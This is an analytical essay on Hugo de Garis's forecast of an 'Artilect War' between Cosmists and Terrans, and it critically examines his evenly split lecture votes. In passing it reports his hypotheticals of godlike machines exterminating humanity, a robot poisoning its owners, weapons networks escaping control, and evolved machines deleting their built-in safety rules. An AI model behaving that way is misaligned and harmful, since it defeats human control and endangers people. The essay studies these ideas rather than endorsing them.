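# Hugo de Garis's audience votes on whether to build godlike machines

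## De Garis's forecast and its opposing camps

Hugo de Garis is an Australian researcher who spent about two decades trying to build artificial brains. He often ended his public lectures by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build machines vastly more intelligent than itself, at the risk of being exterminated by them. The votes usually split almost evenly. In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper, de Garis took this as a sign that the question would divide society bitterly and worsen the war he expected over it.

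### A brain builder's warning

De Garis was born in Sydney in 1947 and took degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics. He left Australia at 23 and worked for years in the European computer industry. At about 40 he went back to university in Brussels for a doctorate in artificial intelligence, where he used a genetic algorithm, a software imitation of natural selection. He generated about a hundred small neural networks with random connections, scored each on a task such as making a pair of stick legs walk, kept the best, copied them with random changes, and repeated the cycle hundreds of times.

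He moved to Japan in 1992 and set out to do this in electronic hardware, announcing that he would have an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. The project's machine could evolve a circuit of about a thousand neurons in seconds and handle some 75 million neurons in all. But in *The Artilect War*, a book-length manuscript, de Garis (2001) conceded that he still had no artificial brain to show. After a spell at a Brussels laboratory he moved to Utah State University, and from 2006 he worked at universities in China. There he directed the "China-Brain Project", a four-year, 3-million-yuan attempt to assemble a brain from 15,000 evolved modules. He retired in 2010.

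The warnings started before the hardware did. De Garis (1989), in *What If AI Succeeds?*, an article in *AI Magazine*, predicted that the question of who or what should be the dominant species would come to dominate global politics in the 21st century, and called for a world conference on it. He wrote a companion piece for philosophers the same year, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), which already had the two hostile camps in it. The manuscript of 2001 grew into a book of the same title in 2005, and the conference paper, de Garis's *The Artilect War* (2008), boiled the book down to eleven pages for the First AGI Conference in Memphis. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with a human range of abilities.)

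By his own account, de Garis tried to interest the philosopher Peter Singer in the subject, and Singer wrote back that he could not decide whether de Garis was a "total flake" or a "genius ahead of his time".

### Artilects, Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

De Garis calls a machine vastly more intelligent than any human an *artilect*, short for "artificial intellect." He estimated the difference by comparing processing rates. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections, each carrying at most 10 bits per second, so it handles 10¹⁶ bits per second. He then assumed that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would continue until one atom could store one bit, around 2020. A hand-held object would then hold about 10²⁴ bits. If each atom could switch in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the object would process something like 10⁴⁰ bits per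 second, a trillion trillion times the brain's rate. An artilect the size of an asteroid would reach 10⁵² bits per second.

These figures are for raw processing. De Garis accepted that speed alone would not make a machine intelligent, and he expected neuroscience to supply the missing design principles over several decades. By the end of 2020, no computer had one-bit-per-atom memory. His political forecast could still come true, since it requires only that people come to believe godlike machines are possible.

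De Garis uses *Cosmist* for someone who wants artilects built despite the risk to humanity, and *Terran* for someone who opposes ever building them because of that risk. The names come from "cosmos" and "terra", the earth. De Garis said he had chosen labels biased towards the Cosmists because he was one himself. People who voted "Terran" at his talks did so under a name he had picked to suggest an inward-looking view.

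*Cyborgs*, his third camp, want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Some of them hoped this would end the dispute, since nobody would be left to feel threatened. De Garis thought this naive, because it would work only if all of humanity converted at the same rate. By his figures, even a cubic millimetre of implant would have billions of trillions of times the computing power of the brain around it, so a Terran would regard the person as "an artilect in human disguise". He imagined a mother who has such an implant put into her newborn and finds that she has, in effect, lost the child. He thought Cyborgs would worsen the conflict, because frightened Terrans could not identify them by sight.

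### The case for building them

De Garis was moved most by what he called the "big picture" argument. People live for about eighty years on one planet, orbiting one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. On that scale, he argued, even human extinction counts for little, whereas an immortal artilect could travel through the universe and come to understand it. He liked to illustrate this with a story in which an alien visits the earth three billion years ago, finds only bacteria, and alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into many-celled creatures. As a result, there will never be plants, animals, Einstein or Beethoven's Ninth. If that was a tragedy, he said, then so is a decision to stop evolution at the human level.

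The story is good, but it persuades in large part because its listeners are many-celled creatures. For bacteria, the same story would be an argument for the alien. De Garis partly admitted this when he said that the rise of larger organisms was "no picnic" for the bacteria they ate.

His next arguments drew on religious feeling. He regarded the traditional faiths as superstition but felt the impulse behind them himself, and he saw the artilect as a god that a scientist could believe in because people could actually build it. He expected Cosmism to become a "scientist's religion", with the energy and fanaticism of earlier new religions. He added that curiosity and striving are in our genes, so humanity could hardly leave such a project alone.

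De Garis called the remaining two arguments on the Cosmist list, economic and military momentum, "passive" because they differ in kind from the others. He foresaw enormous industries selling household robots, teaching machines and conversational companions, with millions of livelihoods depending on them. He also foresaw a rivalry between the United States and China in which neither defence ministry could let the other get ahead in intelligent weapons, and public opposition would only drive the work into secrecy. These are reasons to think that ordinary politics could not stop artilects, rather than reasons to want them, so they belong in the forecast of war.

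### The case for stopping them

The Terrans argue that nobody could know how an artilect would regard human beings. De Garis pointed out that people swat mosquitoes without a thought, even though a mosquito is a piece of engineering far beyond the powers of 20th-century science. The Terrans conclude that the only way to eliminate the risk of extermination is never to build the machines. De Garis did not claim that the danger was likely, and he allowed that it might be remote. People accept some risk in almost everything else they do, but his Terrans insist on zero because the whole species is at stake.

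They also deny that anyone could calculate the risk, an argument de Garis based on his own laboratory work. He evolved circuits by keeping those that scored well, usually without trying to understand how they worked. With effort an engineer might analyse a finished circuit, but could not predict the behaviour of the next one, still less of a brain made from thousands of them. De Garis believed that anything as complex as an artilect would have to be evolved too. He dismissed Isaac Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics", the fictional built-in rules that stop robots from harming people, because random mutation would alter such rules and a clever enough machine could remove them.

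The Cosmists' opponents would also resent them for risking everyone's life, including the lives of people who had refused the risk. Moving the work to a distant planet would not resolve this grievance, because the artilects could come back.

De Garis's forecast of war depends on the Terrans striking early. He reasoned from these premises that they can no longer win once artilects or advanced Cyborgs exist, so if they use force at all, they must use it before then. They would consider killing a few million Cosmists justified to save billions of lives. The Cosmists can follow this reasoning too and will arm themselves in advance, which gives the Terrans more reason to hurry. This is the familiar logic of pre-emptive war, and it holds only if nothing short of killing would keep artilects from being built. A ban that inspectors could reliably enforce would remove the reason to strike. De Garis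 doubted that such a ban was possible, because if a lone researcher could one day do the work in a basement, enforcement would take something close to a police state.

### From household robots to war

De Garis's forecast begins harmlessly, with people buying robots that clean, teach and chat, and replacing them every few years with better ones. In time the owners notice that the gap between the machines and themselves is closing, and they start to ask how far it will go. Preachers and politicians join a debate that researchers and intellectuals have been having for years, and parties form around the Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg positions. The debate turns violent, with arson at robot factories and the assassination of company heads.

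The two main versions differ after that point. In the 2001 manuscript, some disaster tips the balance, perhaps a household robot that poisons its owners or a weapons network that slips out of control. The United Nations tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. Countries that depend on the industry (de Garis suggested Japan) resist until further accidents, and perhaps an embargo, change their minds. The Cosmists go underground, and a few hundred of them, posing as a mining company, leave for an asteroid to build artilects and weapons in secret. The Terrans find out. De Garis offered this last part only as a sample scenario. In the shorter, blunter 2008 paper, Terrans seize a world government in a coup and begin a global purge, and the Cosmists, who have been expecting it, strike back.

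By the end of the 2001 version, nearly every government on earth is Terran. De Garis wrote in it that his "gut feeling" was that most people would side with the Terrans once the choice became real. That expectation fits poorly with the importance he gave to evenly divided audiences.

The forecast also depends on timing. De Garis used the term "climbing time" for the interval between the first machines with signs of real intelligence and the point when machine intelligence rapidly moves beyond human reach. He thought that if this took less than about five years, there would be no Artilect War, because people would not have had time to form camps and arm themselves. He expected it to take at least ten years and probably many more. He also considered eight ways humanity might escape catastrophe. He found one of them quite plausible, in which people get used to the artilects and the artilects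 lose interest and leave the planet, but he set it aside because he could not imagine responsible Terran leaders taking the chance.

### "Gigadeath"

De Garis expected deaths in the billions, which he called "gigadeath". He got this estimate by graphing deaths in major wars, with 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second, and extending the curve to the late 21st century. He did not base it on a study of how Cosmists and Terrans would fight.

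His arithmetic is roughly right. Steady exponential growth from 1 million deaths in 1815 to between 50 and 100 million in 1945, extended to 2090, gives between about 4 and 17 billion deaths, the upper figure being about twice the number of people now alive. But three wars are weak evidence for a trend, especially when they are the three that fit it, and when he published the graph, more than sixty years had passed without another war that continued the trend. Even if the trend holds, it predicts only the size of a major war late in the century, and is not evidence that the artilect question would start one.

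### His own divided allegiance

For about ten years de Garis presented both sides and declined to choose, until friends told him it was hypocritical to demand that humanity choose when he had not. He chose Cosmism. "So publicly I'm Terran," de Garis wrote in 2001. "Privately I'm Cosmist." He meant that he was warning people about something he hoped would happen. He thought it would be a "cosmic tragedy" if humanity never built artilects, but he described a recurring nightmare in which they killed his descendants. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and the thought that history might remember him as the "father of gigadeath" horrified him. He kept working on the grounds that near-human machine intelligence was decades away and that useful robots would come first.

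De Garis took his case to the public wherever he could. At the second AGI conference, in 2009, he argued that godlike machines would lead to catastrophe, while J. Storrs Hall, president of the Foresight Institute, argued that they would lead to utopia. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies posted an account of the exchange, *Debate on AGI*. He could be milder in print. De Garis and Halioris (2009), a book chapter calling for research and public discussion, said only that the dispute could cause conflict on a global scale. In his lectures, he described both the godlike machines and the prospect of gigadeath, then asked the audience to vote.

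## What he asked his audiences and what he reported

De Garis described the audience vote in the 2001 manuscript and the 2008 conference paper. He reported the same results both times but worded the question differently.

### The 2001 account

In the first chapter of the manuscript, de Garis imagined a reader asking whether anyone in their right mind would choose to be a Cosmist and risk the annihilation of the species. He replied that millions eventually would. A little further on, he wrote that he often invited lecture audiences who had heard the scenario to vote on whether they would be Terran or Cosmist. He had first expected about 10% to vote Cosmist, but the votes came out "50/50, 60/40, 40/60".

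The number of Cosmists surprised him. By his figures, even the audiences that leaned Terran had about four times as many as he had expected, and those that leaned Cosmist had six times as many. This result is separate from the evenness of the split, which he went on to use and which made him gloomy. If every audience had divided 30/70, his guess would still have been badly wrong, but the split would not have been even.

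De Garis may have meant the three pairs of numbers as the results of three particular votes, or as a range within which most votes fell. His later phrase, "usually around", suggests a range. It also implies that some votes fell outside it, but he did not say how far.

### The yes-or-no question of 2008

In a short section of the paper headed "Vote", de Garis set out the question he usually asked at the end of his talks. It begins "Do you feel personally that humanity should build artilects", and goes on to describe these as godlike and massively intelligent, and to say that highly advanced ones might decide to wipe out humanity. Listeners could answer yes or no, and de Garis reported the answers as a "Cosmist/Terran split", so he counted each yes as a Cosmist and each no as a Terran.

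De Garis reported the same three splits as he had in 2001. He had moved from Utah to China in between, so he had probably spoken to rather different audiences. Either the result was remarkably stable or he was repeating a formula he had settled on years before, and the two passages don't show which.

In the paper's introduction, he reduced the three splits to one and wrote that the vote divides his audiences 50/50. That single figure can hide large majorities. A 60/40 vote would be a landslide in a presidential election. If the Cosmists won half of his votes by 20 points and lost the other half by 20 points, the average would be 50/50, even though no audience had divided evenly.

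### Choosing a side and judging what humanity should do

"Would you be a Terran or a Cosmist?" is a different question from "Should humanity build artilects?" To answer the first, listeners must choose a side in a future conflict that de Garis has just described, in which one side sets out to exterminate the other. They can answer the second without joining either side. Someone who is sure that humanity should never build artilects, but also that killing Cosmists to prevent it would be monstrous, would vote no on the second question but would be unlikely to join the Terrans de Garis forecasts.

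Likewise, a listener who votes yes at the end of a lecture fits de Garis's definition of a Cosmist, but in the manuscript he also expected Cosmists to dedicate their lives to building godlike machines and bitterly oppose any attempt to stop the work. A yes vote doesn't show whether the listener would go that far, and de Garis's forecast of war depends on people who would.

One of de Garis's correspondents, for example, wrote as one of the "Transhuman/Extropian/Cosmist individuals", rejected the prediction of war as the stuff of bad science fiction, and argued that artilects deserved the same respect as any human. This reader would presumably have voted Cosmist without hesitation, and de Garis would have counted the vote that way at a lecture. But the reader was hardly willing to gamble with human survival, having treated the danger as exaggerated.

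De Garis could have answered "Cosmist" to the first question and still left the second to everyone else, because he wanted a majority of humanity to be able to stop the Cosmists.

De Garis may have asked audiences the 2008 question all along and summed it up in his own vocabulary in 2001. If so, his earlier listeners were also judging what humanity should do, and de Garis himself sorted them into camps.

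### Two options, three camps

Several readers of de Garis's early essays complained that he had neglected the Cyborgs. One predicted that the natural human form would gradually be phased out as people enhanced themselves. In the manuscript's chapter of questions and replies, de Garis answered that he had considered dividing society into three groups but had decided against it, "with some measure of compromise". He wanted to keep the scenario simple, and he could easily treat the Cyborgs as a subgroup of the Cosmists.

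He also argued that Terrans would see advanced Cyborgs as artilects anyway. By his figures, someone who gradually converted himself into an asteroid-sized artilect of 10⁴⁰ components would have started with about 10¹⁰ neurons, one part in 10³⁰ of the result.

He conceded that this argument fails for the early stages, when the human and artificial parts of a Cyborg might contribute about equally. But if his account of the war is right, the Terrans must strike before the advanced machines exist, so people would have to take sides during those early stages, when the distinction he dropped for simplicity would still matter.

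These are reasons for having two factions in a forecast. De Garis did not separately explain why the vote offered only two answers, but he evidently carried the factions over into it. He also regarded the decision as binary, because humanity can either build artilects or not, and he repeated the point to Bayley in *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, an interview published by *Vice*. He was right that the outcome is binary, but his own mail shows that opinions are not. One letter, from a former reporter who hoped to make robotic toys for his children, could not be counted as a yes or a no without asking him again. He told de Garis that research should not stop, and then added, "Should we continue unbridled? I don't know."

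In the 2008 paper de Garis counted the Cyborgs as a third camp, but his vote was still a choice between yes and no. Such a vote doesn't show how large each camp is. For example, a hall of 50 Terrans, 30 Cosmists and 20 would-be Cyborgs would split 50/50 if all the Cyborgs voted yes, even though the Terrans would be by far the largest group.

Cyborgs, the people who want to become artilects themselves, would not necessarily vote yes. They might welcome the machines, or they might object to anyone building a separate, superior being that could wipe them out before they finished converting themselves. De Garis counted them as Cosmists in his scenario, but he could not tell from a yes-or-no vote which side they had chosen.

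One letter in the manuscript comes from somebody who had heard de Garis speak at the computer science department of the University of Melbourne. The writer suggested that artilects might gradually become part of human life, and that having a human body might not matter much to being human. The writer doesn't mention a vote in the printed version, though de Garis usually edited the letters somewhat. If he held a vote that day, this listener would have had to choose between two positions without agreeing with either.

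### What de Garis left out

In the two passages about the vote, de Garis gave no dates, places, or attendance figures. He did not report how many votes he had held or how many people voted each way. He also did not say whether people voted by raising their hands or on paper, or whether he counted the votes or judged them by eye. All his figures are multiples of ten, about as precise as a speaker could expect to be from glancing over a room of raised hands.

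Even the simplest reading of his numbers depends on how large the audiences were. If the public were evenly divided and each audience were a random draw from it, an audience of 30 would still split 60/40 or more unevenly, either way, about 36% of the time. An audience of 300 would do so less than once in a thousand lectures. If his audiences were small, the variation between 60/40 and 40/60 could therefore be chance variation around an even split. If they were large, some audiences really did lean Cosmist and others Terran, and he would have needed to explain why.

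He also did not record abstentions. De Garis wrote that he "invited" his audiences to vote, so presumably some people declined. In a hall of 100 people, a 50/50 split could mean 50 votes on each side, or 15 votes on each side and 70 abstentions.

He also mentioned no vote before the talk, only one after it, which makes the surprise he felt in 2001 harder to interpret. His guess of 10% Cosmist and 90% Terran may have been wrong about his listeners from the start, or it may have been right until his lecture on godlike machines changed some of their minds. He had presumably based the guess on people in general, most of whom had never heard the case for artilects. With a show of hands at the start, he could have measured how much of the difference was due to the lecture.

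It is also unclear what his listeners had heard just before they voted. In the 2008 paper, the vote comes directly after the graph of war deaths that ends in "Billions". If de Garis gave his talks in the same order, the audience had just heard that the dispute would supposedly kill billions, although the question mentions only the danger from the artilects. He did not record whether he had told them which side he was on.

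### Other traces of the vote

No report of an individual vote with a date and a figure has been found, either from de Garis or from someone in the audience, nor has a later poll with the Cyborgs as a third option. The nearest thing to an online poll predates the manuscript. In *Artilects & stuff*, a mailing-list post, den Otter (1999) quoted de Garis's forecast and told readers that they could apparently join a "Cosmists Team" or a "Terrans Team" on the web. Den Otter leaned Terran, "though it sounds a bit Luddite", and noted with a question mark that de Garis seemed to be in charge of both teams. The post gives no membership figures, and even these would show only which side people had signed up for, which is closer to the question of 2001 than to the one of 2008.

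Accounts of de Garis's later appearances add little about his audience votes. He debated Hall before a conference audience in 2009, but IEET recorded only the two men's positions and no vote. He told Bayley that humanity would divide into "two, maybe three" camps, but the published interview doesn't mention how his audiences had divided. In *Hugo de Garis on AI*, Danaylov (2012) introduced a 90-minute conversation with him by describing a war of the Terrans against both the Cosmists and the "Cyborgists", again without mentioning a vote.

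The most recent source is the Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026), a written summary of another 90-minute interview. De Garis was impressed by current AI systems and treated them almost as intellectual companions. He still distinguished Cosmists from Terrans and was still torn between them. The summary doesn't mention any audience votes, and no statement he made about them in 2025 or 2026 has been found. This is only weak evidence that he had stopped polling audiences, since an interview gives him no audience to poll.

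## Whether an even split makes a conflict more bitter

De Garis wrote in 2008 that because the votes split so evenly, the war would be "all the more divisive and bitter". He did not explain why two camps of equal size would hate each other more than a majority and a minority would, but most of the elements of an explanation are scattered through his writing.

### The argument in five steps

At its strongest, the argument runs like this:

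1. Audiences who have just heard the case for artilects and the case against them divide about evenly.
2. Society will also divide about evenly, once smarter machines make everyone face the same question.
3. When the camps are about equal, neither can outvote or crush the other quickly, and both have time to organise and arm.
4. One side believes that the survival of the human species is at stake, and the other that humanity's highest purpose is, so neither will give way for the sake of peace.
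5. The conflict will therefore be longer and more bitter than if one camp were small.

De Garis left the second step unsaid. Suppose for the moment that it is true.

The argument depends most on its third step, as a passage in the 2001 manuscript shows. There de Garis listed ways humanity might escape catastrophe. In the first, a huge Terran majority kills a few million Cosmists before they can organise, which saves everyone else. He could not see this happening. He expected Cosmists like himself to notice the rise of the artilect first, and the two camps later to become aware of the problem "in roughly equal numbers", with time to prepare "politically, ideologically, and militarily". In his forecast, then, rough equality is part of why billions would die rather than millions.

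De Garis also thought that having very powerful arguments on both sides would make the conflict more bitter. The votes fit this well, since his listeners still divided after hearing him lecture on both sides. If Cosmists were merely ignorant of the danger, or Terrans of the possibilities, the lecture should have shrunk one of the camps. More public education might therefore not settle the matter either.

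De Garis could have made more of the size of the stake. Closely divided countries usually live with their divisions, partly because the losers of one election can hope to win the next. Terrans would have no such hope, because no later vote could remove an artilect that resisted. Cosmists could wait, and de Garis expected a new generation to take up the dream again after every defeat. But the permanence of a Terran defeat gives Terrans a reason to fight whether Cosmists are half of humanity or a hundredth of it, so it makes the conflict more dangerous without making the even split more important.

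Someone could also dispute the fourth step by arguing that artilects would be kind. Ben Goertzel, a researcher in artificial general intelligence, debated de Garis in 2025 and again in 2026, when the organisers asked whether an Artilect War was inevitable. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Goertzel responds* (2026) lists "indifference or compassion" in a superintelligence among the topics he discussed, but it gives only topics and times and doesn't record his answer to either question. De Garis had already answered the general objection in 2001 by saying that Terrans would want a certainty nobody could give them.

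### Evidence from civil wars

Economists who study civil wars have independently reached a conclusion close to the third step. They use *polarisation* to mean the degree to which a population is divided into a few internally united and mutually opposed groups. In a theoretical model by Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray, conflict is greatest when the population consists of two groups of equal size. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, in *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars* (2005), looked for the same pattern in 138 countries between 1960 and 1999.

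Earlier researchers had mostly used a measure called fractionalisation, which is the probability that two people picked at random belong to different groups. It is highest in countries with many small groups, and it had predicted civil war poorly. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol thought this was because many small groups have trouble acting together, whereas a large minority facing a majority does not. They quoted the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, who had argued that rebels find it easiest to coordinate when one group identifies with the government and another of similar size identifies with the rebellion. In both this argument and de Garis's reasoning about the two camps having time to prepare, equality matters because it makes each side able to fight.

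The index that Montalvo and Reynal-Querol used is

RQ = 4 × Σ πᵢ²(1 − πᵢ),

where πᵢ is the share of the population in group i, and the 4 makes the highest possible value 1. With only two groups, of shares p and 1 − p, the sum is p²(1 − p) + (1 − p)²p. This simplifies to p(1 − p), so the index is 4p(1 − p), exactly twice the fractionalisation measure. Applied to de Garis's figures, with 30/70 added for comparison, it gives:

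| Cosmist/Terran split | Chance that two random people are in different camps | Polarisation index |
|---|---|---|
| 10/90 (his guess) | 18% | 0.36 |
| 30/70 | 42% | 0.84 |
| 40/60 or 60/40 | 48% | 0.96 |
| 50/50 | 50% | 1 |

The average country in the study scored 0.51 for ethnic polarisation. A world divided 10/90 would score 0.36, and one divided 40/60 would score 0.96, the same as Guatemala, which was 55% Ladino and 42% Maya. After allowing for income, population, terrain, democracy and other factors, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found that a rise of 0.24 in the index, one standard deviation, increased the probability of civil war by 67%. By the same regression, moving from a 10/90 split to an even one, which scores 1, would multiply the odds of civil war by a little over four, while moving from 40/60 to an even split would raise them by only about 10%.

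So if Cosmists and Terrans were like ethnic groups, de Garis would have been right to find the votes alarming, and it would hardly matter whether the true split was 50/50 or 60/40.

This comparison calls for caution because Montalvo and Reynal-Querol measured whether a country had a civil war in a given five-year period, while de Garis's claim is about how bitter a war would be. They also found exactly two groups in only 3.6% of countries. If Cyborgs formed a camp of their own, a world of 50% Terrans, 30% Cosmists and 20% Cyborgs would score 0.88 on the polarization index instead of 1, which is still high.

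The formula is also open to dispute. It is based on a measure of polarisation that Esteban and Ray derived from a few axioms. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025) showed in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization* that this derivation depends on an unnecessary assumption, that individuals are infinitely divisible. Without it, a broader family of indices satisfies the same axioms, so the second decimal place in the table shouldn't be given much weight.

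The results for religion are a bigger problem for de Garis, because he expected Cosmism to become a religion. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found that religious polarisation had no statistically significant effect when they tested it without religious fractionalisation, or when they included the ethnic measures as well, although seven of the ten countries with the highest religious polarisation had civil wars. Ethnic polarisation remained significant throughout. The closest thing to Cosmism in their data is therefore the weaker predictor, and even a religion usually has congregations, schools and families behind it, while de Garis's Cosmists had only a vote, possibly by show of hands.

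### Torn listeners and hostile camps

Calculating the index requires knowing what the groups are. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol discussed this difficulty for income, where nobody can say exactly where the middle class starts, and considered ethnic groups "less controversial". They then assumed that a person either belongs to a group or doesn't, and that any two groups are equally far apart. These assumptions are reasonable for a country whose people know who is Maya and who is Ladino. They are much less reasonable for opinions about artilects, because one person might vote yes with total conviction and another might vote yes after wavering.

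De Garis's own observations suggest that the second kind of voter was common. In the 2008 paper, between reporting the splits and predicting the bitter war, he remarked that "most people, like myself, are highly ambivalent about artilect building". This is the best objection to his argument. His question offered only two answers, with no way to say "unsure" or "it depends". People who are torn may well divide about evenly when they have to pick one, without becoming two hostile camps.

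In a country where 20% of people are committed Terrans, 20% are committed Cosmists, and 60% are torn, the vote is 50/50 if the torn people divide equally when made to choose. The index calculated from that vote is 1. But the torn people have no loyalty to either camp. If each of them counts as a group of one, the index is only about 0.26, lower than the 0.36 for the 10/90 division that de Garis had expected and found less worrying. A country where everyone was committed and evenly divided would produce the same vote, but its prospects for civil peace would be very different.

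De Garis wrote that his listeners were awed by what artilects could become and horrified by the prospect of "a gigadeath artilect war", so part of their ambivalence was fear of the war itself. People who fear a war sometimes fight in it anyway, but the fear also gives them a reason to look for a compromise, such as a limit on how intelligent machines may become. It is therefore strange to count their votes as evidence that the war will be worse.

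De Garis had a reply at the end of the 2001 manuscript. He described his own divided feelings and predicted that millions would come to share them. He added that almost everyone is probably part Cosmist and part Terran, "which may explain why this issue is so divisive".

De Garis may be right that nearly everyone is drawn to both sides, which would explain why his audiences split so evenly and why the result surprised him. But "divisive" can mean that a question is hard to decide or that it sets people against each other, and he went from the first meaning to the second without arguing for it. Someone who is drawn to the other side's view has at least some reason to understand the people who hold it. One example is de Garis himself, a Cosmist who warned the public about Cosmism.

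Inner conflict can make people harsher, because they attack in others what they are trying to suppress in themselves, and political parties are good at turning a weak preference into an identity. De Garis expected parties to form, followed by Terran vigilantes and hate groups. If he was right, torn people could later become enemies. But the parties and vigilantes would have caused the bitterness, and a vote taken decades earlier among undecided people would give little indication of how strong it would be.

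Ambivalence also makes an even split fragile. Torn people respond to many of the same hopes and fears, so a shock that frightens one of them is likely to frighten most of the others, and they will tend to move in the same direction. De Garis, who attributed the even votes to this ambivalence, thought that fear would push most people to the Terran side once machines began to do real harm, even if they had some sympathy for the Cosmists.

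### A war without an even split

De Garis's main account of the war starts from that shift in opinion. When the fighting begins in the manuscript's sixth chapter, probably every country is officially Terran, and the Cosmists who fight are a colony of several hundred people on an asteroid. In his closing summary, too, "most of society" turns against smarter artilects before the war. If even 1% of humanity were still Cosmist by then, the polarisation index would be 0.04, about a ninth of its value for a 10/90 split, but de Garis still expected billions of deaths.

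The bitterness in this account comes from persecution rather than an even split. Terran governments conduct an "artilect-witch-hunt". Universities dismiss committed Cosmists, agents spy on them in their homes, and fanatics may murder some of them. If the Terrans destroy the first Cosmist groups, younger Cosmists take their place and hate the Terrans even more. A persecuted minority might come to feel this way, and such hatred becomes more plausible as the minority gets smaller and more isolated.

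The number of deaths depends on weapons. De Garis argued that a conflict will probably be major if the two sides hate each other enough to kill and have "the same level of 21st century military technology". In his scenario, the Cosmists include some of the richest and most brilliant people on earth, and they develop a secret weapon, perhaps a plague of molecular machines that destroys human brains. He compared the resulting stand-off to the nuclear balance between the United States and the Soviet Union. Equality in weapons has little to do with how many people are on each side, since a few hundred Cosmists with the right weapon could threaten billions of Terrans.

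His list of possible escapes from catastrophe has the same tension. He ruled out a quick Terran victory by making the camps roughly equal, but he ruled out Cosmism dying out by saying that "only a few hundred dedicated Cosmist genii" would be enough to build artilects. When he considered an escape into deep space, he imagined the Cosmists as outcasts from a "vast Terran majority", though he added "if that happens". The few hundred geniuses could prevent a quick Terran victory however the audiences voted, if they hid well enough.

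An even split fits better with the 2008 version, in which the Terrans seize a world government in a coup. A movement with a vast majority would not normally need a coup. The Cosmists in that version also have their own military, which suggests a larger following than a single asteroid could hold. But de Garis's Terrans expect their first strike to kill only a few million Cosmists, and an evenly divided world of eight billion would have about four billion. Far fewer Terrans would presumably agree to kill half of humanity to protect the other half.

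The Terrans could avoid this problem by killing only the people who build artilects and their leaders, and leaving the sympathisers alone. That is probably what de Garis had in mind. But a vote at a lecture includes sympathisers as well as fighters, so an even split needn't mean that the two sides would have equal numbers of fighters.

The best way to reconcile the votes with the war is to put them at different stages. Opinion might be evenly divided for decades, while the machines are useful and nobody has been hurt. During that time the Cosmists could acquire money, laboratories, political protection and weapons. By the time a disaster turned the majority against them, they would be too strong to crush. This explanation is coherent, and the even split plays a part in it, but it doesn't require anything close to half the population to be Cosmists. Even if de Garis's first guess had been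 right and only one person in ten were a Cosmist, that would be 800 million people today, and his scenario requires only some billionaires, some weapons researchers and a few hundred colonists from among them.

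## Whether lecture audiences show how society would divide

De Garis's forecast assumes that society would divide roughly as his audiences did. He never argued for this assumption, but it has some support. He held the votes often and reported the same range of results in 2001 and 2008, so a single unusual audience can't explain them. The results also contradicted his guess that only one listener in ten would vote Cosmist, so he wasn't just remembering what he had expected to see, although an even split did suit his forecast of a bitter war.

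His voters had also just heard the question explained, whereas pollsters mostly ask people who have given such questions little thought. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, only about half had thought with any frequency about AI's long-term effects on society. If the public is going to spend decades arguing about artilects, people who have already heard the arguments may be a better guide to its future opinions than people who haven't. The political scientist James Fishkin built a polling method on this idea, in which people hear both sides before they answer. Unlike de Garis, who polled whoever came to his lectures, Fishkin starts with a random sample.

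### Who comes to a lecture

Self-selected audiences can differ greatly from the public and from each other. In 2011 James Barrat and Ben Goertzel emailed a two-question survey to people who had attended AGI-11, a later meeting in the series where de Garis had presented his 2008 paper. One true-or-false question asked whether AGI would be "a net positive event for humankind". Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that about 85% of the 60 respondents answered "true". More than 200 people had registered for the meeting, so most didn't reply, and several who did complained that the survey needed more options.

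A public lecture at Harvard in March 2026 drew a very different crowd. The speaker was Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before the talk. The median listener put the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent, at about 50%, assuming that nobody interfered with the AI companies. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023, without that assumption, gave a median of 5%. Among the listeners, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys, 70% of American voters (2023) and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates (2024) agreed with the same statement.

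De Garis might have concluded that humanity was overwhelmingly Cosmist if he had polled the AGI-11 conference, and the opposite if he had polled the Harvard audience. Both groups answered questions other than his, and opinion could have changed between 2011 and 2026, but a gap this wide is hard to explain by wording and dates alone.

His audiences were presumably less extreme than either, since he spoke in computer science departments as well as at conferences. Even so, they probably leaned towards the machines compared with the general public. Bryson Gillette sorted adults by how they thought "superhuman AI" should be developed. The 16% who wanted companies to carry on through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible, were two-thirds male, mostly under 55, and much more likely than average to work in technology. Among people who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported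 unrestricted development, which is about the split de Garis reported. (The same people gave even more support to heavily regulated development, so at least a few of them must have supported both.)

A mostly male audience would not be enough to produce an even split, because a randomly chosen room of men would still lean heavily towards caution. Assuming that about half of adults are men, Bryson Gillette's figures imply that roughly 22% of men and 11% of women wanted to carry on. About 59% of men thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe.

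### What a bigger hall would and would not fix

Chance explains some of the variation between his votes. If the public is evenly divided and an audience of n people is a random sample of it, the share voting Cosmist will vary between audiences with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / n). For 100 people this is 5 percentage points, so about 96% of audiences will split somewhere between 40/60 and 60/40, and chance alone could produce the whole range de Garis reports. For 400 people the standard deviation is 2.5 points. Most audiences would then be between 45% and 55% Cosmist, and a split of at least 60/40 in either direction would occur less than once in ten thousand lectures.

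If his halls were that large, the likeliest cause of the spread is that different kinds of people had come.

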